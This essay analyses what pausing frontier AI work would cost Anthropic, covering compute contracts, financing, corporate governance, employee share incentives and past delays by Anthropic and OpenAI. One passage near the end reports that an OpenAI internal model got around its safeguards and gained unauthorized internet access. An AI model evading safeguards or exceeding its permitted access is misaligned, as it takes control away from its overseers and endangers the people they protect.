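Anthropic could get out of the SpaceX contracts fairly quickly. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the contracts cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and that Anthropic could leave the first by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. But this probably wouldn't improve the figures in the table, because Anthropic seems to have counted those contracts only up to the point where it could leave. Of the $69.8 billion Anthropic reported as due in the first year, about $45.8 billion was for longer-term contracts and $4.3 billion was conditional or terminable. The remaining amount, roughly $20 billion, would pay for about six months of SpaceX's capacity.

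Some of the conditional contracts might end on their own. Several suppliers still have to raise money for the data centers they have promised, and lenders would be much less willing to provide it if Anthropic, the future tenant, had just given up its income. Cape Fear Advisors noted that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's agreement with the supplier Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure its building. But even if every conditional or terminable contract lapsed, Anthropic would gain only about six months, because almost none of the money owed under those contracts is due in the first year.

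Resale could help much more. In August, Capelouto (2026) reported in *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* that both companies had wanted space in a West Virginia data center that Anthropic ended up renting for $45 billion. They might still want it. But offering so much of Anthropic's capacity at once would push prices down. Much of that capacity uses Google's specialized chips, which a credit analyst quoted in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) considered harder to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them.

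The most likely buyers of Anthropic's computers are the companies it worries about. If Anthropic stopped because it feared that AI was advancing too fast, selling to these rivals would fund its pause by helping them go faster. It could refuse to sell to other frontier developers, but it would then receive less money. The cost of stopping therefore depends partly on how much Anthropic cares whether stopping slows AI progress.

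Anthropic could borrow some money, but on poor terms. Under an agreement from March, it can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments, enough for about four more months without revenue. The interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, as it surely would if it stopped selling. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price.

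Broadcom has a financial reason to keep Anthropic out of default because it has guaranteed part of the financing for equipment that Anthropic leases. Its losses on one $63 billion deal could reach about $43 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* reports that Google similarly supports the rent on several data centers that Anthropic uses. Suppliers in this position might accept smaller or later payments to keep Anthropic out of bankruptcy. They would have less reason to do so if Anthropic could still earn money but had chosen to stop.

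With all these adjustments, Anthropic could probably stop training for a year without running out of money, and might manage two or three years if its revenue declined slowly. It also seems able to afford ending sales for a year, but winning back the customers afterward would be much harder.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to accept some of these costs. The 2023 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a pledge, since withdrawn, that covered pausing both the training of larger models and the release of new ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a summary from the same period, called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy. A company can pause only if it can pay its bills in the meantime, so anyone who took the pledge seriously would expect Anthropic to keep large reserves and be careful about signing contracts it could not cancel.

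Anthropic has kept large reserves, and when it published its prospectus it still had most of the money it had ever raised. The 2023 commitment also covered only the two milder kinds of stop, in which the company would keep selling its existing models. By the estimates above, it could afford such a pause for three years even if it lost half its revenue on the first day.

Anthropic's contracts are harder to reconcile with the promise. It signed the Microsoft agreement in November 2025, while the promise was in force. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, then signed the Google contract in March and the Amazon contract in April, and reached its agreements with SpaceX between May and October. The order suggests that Anthropic felt freer to take on fixed obligations once it no longer had to be ready to pause. The dates alone cannot show that it dropped the promise so that it could sign these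 contracts, because contracts this large take time to negotiate and the company gave other reasons for changing its policy.

EconoTimes reported that Amodei told a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic guards against buying too much capacity by planning around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. That protects the company if sales disappoint, but not necessarily in a deliberate pause, when sales might not grow at all. Anthropic keeps some flexibility in the data centers it is developing with partners, where it secures the buildings early but waits to commit to chips until it knows more about its needs. A company preparing for a long pause would want many more arrangements like that.

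### How OpenAI and Google compare

OpenAI has lost more money than Anthropic on its operations. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives the main figures from OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public: revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, or $1.60 for every dollar earned. Anthropic did no better that year relative to its size, losing more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was losing only about three cents per dollar. In October, OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). It was then trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If OpenAI still spends much more than it earns, it would depend on investors sooner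 than Anthropic would in a pause, and those investors are paying for growth. It could cut its losses by training less, but it might then struggle to raise the next round.

Google could stop developing frontier models and still have its search, advertising and cloud businesses. In June, Axios reported that it planned to raise $80 billion to invest in AI, but it can rent any computers it doesn't need to other developers. Anthropic alone has promised it at least $121.3 billion through July 2033, an average of about $16.5 billion a year, and expects to take another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's chips from 2028. A halt would still hurt Google if rivals' AI products drew people away from its search engine. But renting out computers would make up for part of the loss, and Google would be in much less danger of failing to pay its bills than a developer without its other businesses. Google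 would probably lose more if Anthropic stopped than if Google itself did, since Anthropic is one of its largest customers and Google also owns shares in it and guarantees some of the rent on its data centers.

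## Whether investors, founders and employees would allow it

Real power over a decision by Anthropic to stop lies with the seven founders, the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and, more than one might expect, the employees. Public shareholders could not vote the decision down, and they would probably lose if they sued over it. Suppliers and lenders could not forbid it either, though they could gain control of what remained if the company ran out of money.

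### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation have wide discretion, but they must ultimately use it for the shareholders' benefit. They would struggle to defend closing a profitable business to protect strangers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. They may decide that the danger to everyone else outweighs the shareholders' loss, as long as they take that loss into account.

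The statute protects such a decision if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve. A pause in training after alarming test results would almost certainly meet this standard, but permanently ending all sales because of a general worry might not. Courts have decided few cases under these provisions, so a cautious board would record what it had found, what shareholders stood to lose and why it decided to stop.

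Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue directors for getting the balance wrong. At a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Two percent of Anthropic was worth about $30 billion at the price of its November share sale, so going public made it far easier to sue. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives a closing price of $87.64 on November 23, at which about 23,000 shares would be enough.

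People whom a dangerous model might harm have no such right unless they own enough shares. The law lets Anthropic's directors stop for the public's sake, but the public can't use the balancing rule to force them to.

Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that pursuing its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quoted a further warning that the company's decisions might conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term. Because investors received these warnings before they bought, they would find it hard to claim that a stop came without notice.

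A better claim might be that Anthropic already planned to stop when it sold the shares and did not say so. Under federal securities law, even a small investor can sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important fact. The risk is greatest soon after a share sale, and Amodei announced the delay to the next training run 11 days after trading began. Such a suit could cost Anthropic money, but it would not make the company resume training.

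### What suppliers and lenders can enforce

Anthropic's contracts bind it regardless of how dangerous its directors think AI is. Google and Amazon can demand the minimum payments it promised them, and its public purpose does not excuse it from paying. But American courts normally make a company that breaks a contract pay damages, and they rarely order it to carry on a business. Google could therefore demand its money, but it could not force Anthropic to train a model.

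Lenders usually have more ways to act. After a default they can typically demand early repayment of the whole loan, and some can seize assets the borrower pledged as security. If a company stops paying its debts, creditors can also ask a court to put it into bankruptcy. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 2007 that creditors of an insolvent company can sue its directors on the company's behalf. Directors of an insolvent company who kept spending on safety research while bills went unpaid would therefore be taking a serious legal risk.

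Bankruptcy could undo the stop. Anthropic's models would be among its most valuable assets, and whoever ran the company under the court's supervision would have to protect creditors' interests, which could mean selling the models to a developer that intended to keep going. Directors who deleted the models first could face claims for destroying property that creditors were relying on. A board that wanted a lasting stop would therefore need to begin while the company could still pay its bills. Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments, so it could keep paying for a few years at most unless its suppliers agreed to take less.

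### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to make decisions. The table combines descriptions by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and by Zvi.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | 49.9% of general shareholder votes, however many shares exist | Yes |
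| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general shareholder votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Special matters only, almost entirely in proportion to shares pledged to charity | No |
| N | Amazon, Google, Anthropic's own charitable fund | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

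Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. By the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder's Class A shares carry another 1.6% of the total vote, so the seven control about 61% when they agree. If the founders can't form a majority, the Class F share follows the split among the public's votes, so public investors could decide a shareholder vote.

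Shareholder votes would rarely settle whether to train a model, because Delaware law has the board run the company, and the board leaves most decisions to the chief executive. Amodei could order training to stop as part of his normal job, and the stop would last as long as the board tolerated it. Shareholders would have to approve a formal dissolution or a sale of substantially the whole business, and the founders would presumably control that vote too.

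The Trust has the most formal power over the board. Its trustees can remove the directors they elect. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in December 2023 that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). But directors can dismiss a chief executive, and trustees who wanted the company to stop could look for directors who would.

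It is unclear whether these trustees would do that. The Trust's chair runs a global health organization, and the other three trustees are the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. The fifth seat was empty in late October. Zvi considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four made their name by studying how to align AI, though their backgrounds don't rule out a bold decision on safety.

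The Trust's board majority has also been weaker in practice than on paper. Directors it appointed became a majority in April 2026, according to Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the Trust in a forum thread. But loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant by early October. That left three Trust-appointed directors and three others, including Amodei, who could break a tie. While the seat was empty, the Trust's directors could not have forced him to stop by themselves, and he could have ordered a stop with the support of the two other directors the Trust had not appointed.

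The Trust's power also has limits. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Zvi reports that under the structure in the prospectus, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them.

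Under this rule, the founders would need the employees' help in two kinds of dispute. If the Trust's directors ordered a stop that the founders opposed, the founders could reverse it with that help. If Amodei ordered a stop and the Trust's directors dismissed him for it, the founders would need the employees' help to bring him back. If the founders and the Trust both supported a stop, the only obstacle inside the company would be staff who refused to go along with it.

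These arrangements will change if the founders leave. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, and the Class E shares expire with it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Each year, investors could replace only some of the directors they elect, and the Trust would still choose the majority.

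### OpenAI in November 2023

Events at OpenAI had already shown that formal control of a company can give a board little real power. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for investors. On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors voted to remove Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two directors were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, the company's president. Brockman lost his position as chair and resigned the same day.

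The board did not present Altman's removal as a stop on safety grounds, and it didn't order an end to any training run or release. Emmett Shear, whom it appointed interim chief executive that weekend, said it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. By the company's summary, the firm found that the decision resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about safety or "the pace of development." Former directors have continued to give that reason, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that they had testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had misled them.

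The response to Altman's firing nevertheless showed who could overrule a board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Many had money at stake, because the firing put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes further pressure from Microsoft and venture capitalists. Altman returned after five days, three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and the share sale later went ahead.

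The share sale probably made employees more willing to sign the letter, but it is hard to say how much, and they might have revolted without it. Employees also liked Altman, and the board explained so little that even people with no shares had reason to object. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, also signed the letter.

The employees' threat worked partly because the directors wanted OpenAI to survive, or at least could not defend letting it collapse. *The New York Times* reported that Helen Toner, a director, told executives during the crisis that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Few people at OpenAI accepted that argument, but a board that had decided to stop training models would have more reason to make it, and the employees who train models could do such a company little harm by refusing to work.

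Employees could still do harm by working elsewhere. If OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have taken most of the company's knowledge and continued their work there. A company that stopped out of fear would face the same problem, and it would also need to keep the people who protect its existing models from theft and study how those models behave. A board could therefore order a stop over its staff's objections but might gain little safety from it.

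After Altman's return, Anthropic's customers and investors asked whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, then its general counsel, told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could.

Whether investors, founders and employees would allow a stop depends on who orders it. If Amodei ordered it with the other founders' support, employees who objected would have no ousted leader to rally behind. If directors appointed by the Trust ordered it against his wishes, Anthropic might face a crisis much like OpenAI's, but the founders and employees could reverse the decision by voting, without having to threaten to leave.

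Strategic partners might also have more influence than their voting rights give them. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it supplied the company's computers and could hire its staff. Amazon and Google are in a similar position at Anthropic, and could offer its engineers jobs within a day of an unpopular decision to stop.

### What a stop would do to employees' shares

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, and many of them will become millionaires when they can sell their shares, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The price of those shares depends on rapid growth. A long halt would probably lower it sharply even if sales held up for a year, because investors would no longer expect the profits they had paid for. Employees' future pay would also fall, because new share grants would be worth less, unless the company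 made up the difference in cash.

Canelakes reports that most shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the share sale before they can sell, so a stop this winter would hurt people whose savings are largely in one company. By the summer, employees who had sold some of their shares would have less to lose and would find a stop easier to accept. They might therefore prefer to wait, even if they thought the danger was urgent.

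The founders have a longer wait but much more money. Each sold about 3.4 million shares in the November sale for $280 million. They would still be very rich if the rest of their shares became worthless, so fear of losing their comfortable lives can't be what keeps Anthropic going, although they may care about the company's success for other reasons.

The directors elected by the Trust have less at stake in the company than the founders do. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, held 9,410 shares before the sale, worth about $825,000 at the late November price. He is a billionaire, so a stake of that size is unlikely to affect his decision about whether to stop.

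### How giving shares away changes the incentive

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Each owns about 240 million, worth roughly $21 billion at $87.64 a share. If a stop halved the price, each founder's holding would lose $10.5 billion in value. Charities would bear $8.4 billion of that loss and the founder $2.1 billion, if the founder kept the pledge. A founder who intends to keep the pledge thus has much less personal reason to protect the share price. But Canelakes notes that the prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable" statements of intent, so a founder whose fortune shrank could decide to keep more of it.

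About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a program under which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity. The match is three shares for every one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for one for newer employees.

Suppose a longer-serving employee owns 100,000 shares and the price falls by $40. Without a pledge, she loses $4 million. If she has pledged half her shares, she loses $2 million on the half she keeps, but her chosen charities lose

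(50,000 + 150,000) × $40 = $8 million.

She now has less to lose from a stop, though the causes she supports have more to lose. If she values a dollar for those causes at more than 25 cents of her own money, the pledge gives her more reason to worry about the share price. People who give away half their fortune probably value a donated dollar that highly. For a newer employee, whose match is smaller, the threshold is 50 cents.

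Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Working from a *TechCrunch* estimate, Canelakes calculates that the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's matching shares would together be worth about $136 billion at the November sale price. The founders' pledges would add $112 billion. If the price halved, charities would stand to lose about $124 billion, a fifth of what Americans gave to charity in 2025. The fund would also be unlikely to receive more shares after a stop, because Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half.

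A fall in Anthropic's price could reduce funding for AI safety. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year so they would not profit from it personally, according to AsiaOne. A lower price would therefore have little effect on their own fortune, but the nonprofit would have less to give, and AI safety is among the causes the couple have long supported.

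Charitable losses are still a weak reason to take a risk with everyone's lives. If avoiding a catastrophe is worth $50 trillion, a stop that cost charities $124 billion would be justified if it lowered the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. An employee who expected a stop to lower the risk that much should accept the loss to charity. But if she expected rivals to take the company's place, she would see the lost donations as pure waste and could oppose a stop without being selfish.

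The program may also influence the vote on overruling the Trust, because employees who pledge more shares to charity have more Class E votes. Those who pledge the most may be more worried about AI than their colleagues, as several senior staff said they were in September, but they also have the most charitable money that depends on the company's success.

### Kokotajlo's shares and a MIRI researcher's job

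At least one employee of a frontier company has risked most of his wealth over such concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's governance team in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI, and later founded the AI Futures Project. OpenAI's exit papers asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking shares worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated to be roughly 85% of his family's net worth.

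Kokotajlo kept his shares. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the exit terms in *Vox* that May, and Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would not do so. The company dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises not to criticize it. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is still good evidence of what he was willing to give up, because he didn't know then that he would keep the shares. It is weaker evidence about his colleagues, since many others signed.

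When MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team two months after Kokotajlo resigned, Abram Demski lost his salary but had no shares to lose. Severance pay may have offset some of that loss. A researcher earning, say, $150,000 a year would lose $75,000 in half a year without work, less than a twentieth of what Kokotajlo put at risk. Demski also lost a secure place to do research that few other employers would pay for, a loss that is harder to value in dollars.

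Demski and his teammates could not have blocked MIRI's decision by threatening to leave, because MIRI's leaders no longer wanted to fund their work. But Anthropic's leaders would need many of their employees to stay even after a stop, and would be asking thousands of them to accept the kind of loss that Kokotajlo chose for himself.

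## What companies have paid for slowing down so far

Developers have slowed down by postponing a training run or holding back a model while they kept selling others. No frontier company has yet stopped in a way that would put most of its employees' savings at risk. The table lists the main cases, including one in which the government forced a company to withdraw its best products.

| When | What the company went without | For how long | Who chose the timing |
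|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Anthropic's first Claude model | About six months | Anthropic |
| Early 2025 | The launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Until staff finished a risk check | Anthropic |
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos model | About four months | Anthropic |
| June 12–July 1, 2026 | Anthropic's two best models | 19 days | US government |
| September 2026 | Training of OpenAI's most powerful models, and the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Perhaps six weeks | OpenAI |
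| November 2026–January 2027 | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted his explanation that Anthropic had decided the next generation required better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

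Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei wrote that holding models back from customers and the company's own staff had led to "costly delays," according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that this rule does not cover safety, alignment and security work once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use.

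Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Together they make up perhaps 3% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, but a larger share of the teams that build its models. Mathur added that Anthropic had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

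Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that this would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. The skeptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that faking such a public pause would probably drive someone inside the company to expose it.

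There is some evidence that the delay is real. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic's prospectus, published on October 26, disclosed a decision to postpone pretraining a new model "for more than a month," and a false statement there would expose the company to lawsuits. The best-known part of the November announcement had therefore been public for five weeks.

### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest American rival, the delay would use up almost half its lead. It would use up an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers.

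Progress has also sped up, so a delay of the same length can now put a company further behind. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay today loses about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025.

Nobody has published an estimate of what the delay will cost Anthropic in revenue, but a pessimistic one is easy to make. Suppose revenue would have kept growing at 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, and that every future sale now comes six weeks late. Six weeks is about 46% of a quarter, so revenue would be lower by

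1 − 1 ÷ 1.47^0.46 ≈ 16%.

The real loss should be much smaller. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9 and can keep selling and refining them throughout the delay. A model that has not begun pretraining would also have earned nothing for months anyway.

The AI Futures Project examined how much time the delay gives everyone else to prepare. Lifland reported that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's research and development continues while the big training run is delayed, so the company will know more when it begins the run.

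Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things and could both be right. A company can give up weeks of its commercial lead and barely delay dangerous AI, which makes such a pause an inefficient way to slow AI progress. But Anthropic said it mainly wanted to protect the next model from theft and improve its alignment, and the six weeks may be long enough to help with that even if progress hardly slows.

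The less conspicuous 14-day rule might do more to slow AI development. Lifland's group predicts that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Each new model speeds up work on the next, so the waits add up. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay those milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Those figures assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

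The 14-day rule is a small burden on Anthropic today, because customers can use a new model while researchers wait. The burden will grow as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic has so far called the rule an experiment.

### Why Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%

Taken at face value, investors rewarded Anthropic for slowing down. On the day of the announcement, its shares rose by $14.57 to close at $106.45. Its market value rose by about $190 billion to nearly $1.42 trillion, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German investor guide. Each founder's holding gained roughly $3.5 billion on paper.

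Economists usually test such a claim with an event study, which compares what a share did with what it would have done without the news:

unexpected return = actual return − (a + b × market return).

Here *a* is the share's usual drift and *b* is how strongly it moves with the market. Researchers estimate both from the share's returns on earlier days, often 100 or more. They then check whether the unexpected return is larger than the share's ordinary unexplained movements, and whether any other news came out at the same time.

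Anthropic had traded for only six days before November 30, too few to estimate either number reliably. Its price was also volatile. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) traced it from a first trade at $111.50 on November 19 to a low of $73.85 on November 25 and a close of $121.04 on December 3, up 8.3% that day. If AI shares rose 3% on November 30 and Anthropic's normally move one and a half times as much, the market would account for 4.5 percentage points and leave 11.4 unexplained. The shares had risen about 11% on the previous trading day without any such announcement.

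Much else happened around the same time. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that copy an index must buy the shares in it, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explained. About 377 million Anthropic shares changed hands on November 30, equal to 38% of the number sold in the public offering. Some of the buyers were not reacting to Amodei's essay.

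But investors had known about the MSCI change for ten days, so they could have bought earlier and already pushed the price up. Joining an index doesn't guarantee a gain either. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* listed other causes: speculation that November revenue had beaten expectations, reports of an upcoming Anthropic announcement on encryption, and a recovery in technology shares. 中财网's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), a Chinese market report, also cited new "buy" ratings from brokers and bargain hunting after the shares fell below their $83 offer price. It said Amodei's proposals had eased some investors' worries about how carefully the company develops its models.

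The timing of the rise helps a little in identifying its cause. At 8:53 a.m. in New York, EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that the shares were up by more than 3% before the market opened, and attributed this to the index change. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported the delay at 9:07. The shares opened at 9:30 at $96.71, up 5.3%. Two thirds of the day's gain came after the open, when anyone trading on the headline had had more than 20 minutes to do so.

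If the news broke between the first two reports, only about two percentage points of the rise fit its timing. But Amodei may have published before 8:53, and investors may have needed hours to take in an essay of more than 4,000 words. Later that day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own call for limits on AI, which may have reassured investors that Anthropic would not be slowing down alone.

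Even an ideal event study might have missed the cost of the delay. In Gan's model of three racing labs, arriving a month late lowers a lab's expected payoff by about 2.75%. If the announcement meant that Anthropic would arrive six weeks late, its value should have fallen by 3.8%, or about $47 billion. If it meant a delay of two or three days, the loss would be about 0.2%, or $3 billion. Either effect could easily be lost in a share price that often moves by 10% in a day.

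Investors who had read the prospectus had already taken the training delay into account. October 26 would have been the best day to observe their reaction, but the shares were not yet trading. Buyers later paid $83 a share, above the original range of $70 to $78, so the disclosed delay apparently did not alarm them.

The rise therefore counts against the idea that investors punish any sign of slowing down. If the announcement had reduced Anthropic's value by 5%, the other news would have had to raise it by 22% to produce the same closing price, which is possible but unlikely. The rise does not show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, and it is even weaker evidence about a longer delay. Investors may have been relieved that the delay was only six weeks, or hoped that Amodei's proposed law would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

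### Models that Anthropic held back earlier

Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. Zvi agreed only in part in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances outsiders can't see leave it no choice.

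Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is the first example and may be the most expensive. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that the company had held back the first version for about six months over safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became the best-known AI company, while Claude reached the public the following March. If Claude had come first, Anthropic might have won many of the consumers who still use ChatGPT. Nobody can calculate the loss, because company accounts don't include customers who never signed up.

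A later delay cost much less. In early 2025, days before Anthropic planned to launch Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its safety staff worried that the model might give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Amodei told them to take as long as they needed, according to Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. The model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it that February.

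Anthropic held back its Mythos model for much longer, from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quoted Amodei's estimate that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Any loss of revenue is hard to see, because quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion during those months as customers bought Anthropic's other models as fast as it could supply the computing power. Revenue might have risen even more with Mythos on sale, but Anthropic lost less by holding it back because it already could not meet demand for its existing models.

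### The withdrawal in June

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. This is the closest thing to an experiment on what a pause costs. It is a better test than a pause that a company schedules for a convenient time, because Anthropic did not choose when it happened.

The 19 days fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when Anthropic still more than doubled its revenue and made an operating profit. At its higher third-quarter pace, it would have taken in about $3.5 billion in revenue in 19 days, so the direct loss must have been below that even if customers had bought nothing. If a third of its sales depended on the two models and none of those customers accepted an older one, it lost about $1.2 billion, or a tenth of second-quarter revenue.

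The actual loss was probably smaller, because customers could switch to Anthropic's older models. They may also have had little time to start relying on the newest ones, since Anthropic had held back Mythos until June.

If some customers left for good, the damage would have appeared in the third quarter. Revenue growth did slow then, from 144% to 47%, but few companies could repeat 144% quarterly growth, and competition also increased. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* cited figures from Ramp, a corporate card company, in which that model attracted about 13% of businesses' AI spending, compared with 8% for Anthropic's flagship, Fable. The quarterly totals cannot separate any lasting harm caused by the withdrawal from the effect of a strong new rival.

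The withdrawal shows that Anthropic could lose its best products for almost three weeks and remain profitable. It is weaker evidence of how the company would fare in a voluntary pause of the same length, because during the withdrawal its researchers could keep working on better models, and customers could blame the government rather than wonder whether Anthropic still wanted their business.

### OpenAI's pauses in September

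OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic announced its own delay. Lotz reported that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. On September 28, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's greater capability against its unauthorized behavior. An outside commenter on StanislavKrym's post guessed that these problems had slowed OpenAI by roughly six weeks, about as much as Anthropic's delay.

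Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, but OpenAI told investors in October that it still expected its revenue to grow quickly. It had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before halting its successor, so customers had a new product to buy.

OpenAI was also responding to models that had already misbehaved. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra anyway could have led to lawsuits, new restrictions or another attack like the one on Hugging Face, so the halt may have saved the company money. Anthropic says no such incident prompted its November delay, which makes that delay somewhat better evidence of a willingness to pay for caution.

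### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic accepted a loss rather than drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The contract in dispute was worth up to $200 million, about as much as Anthropic earned each day by the third quarter.

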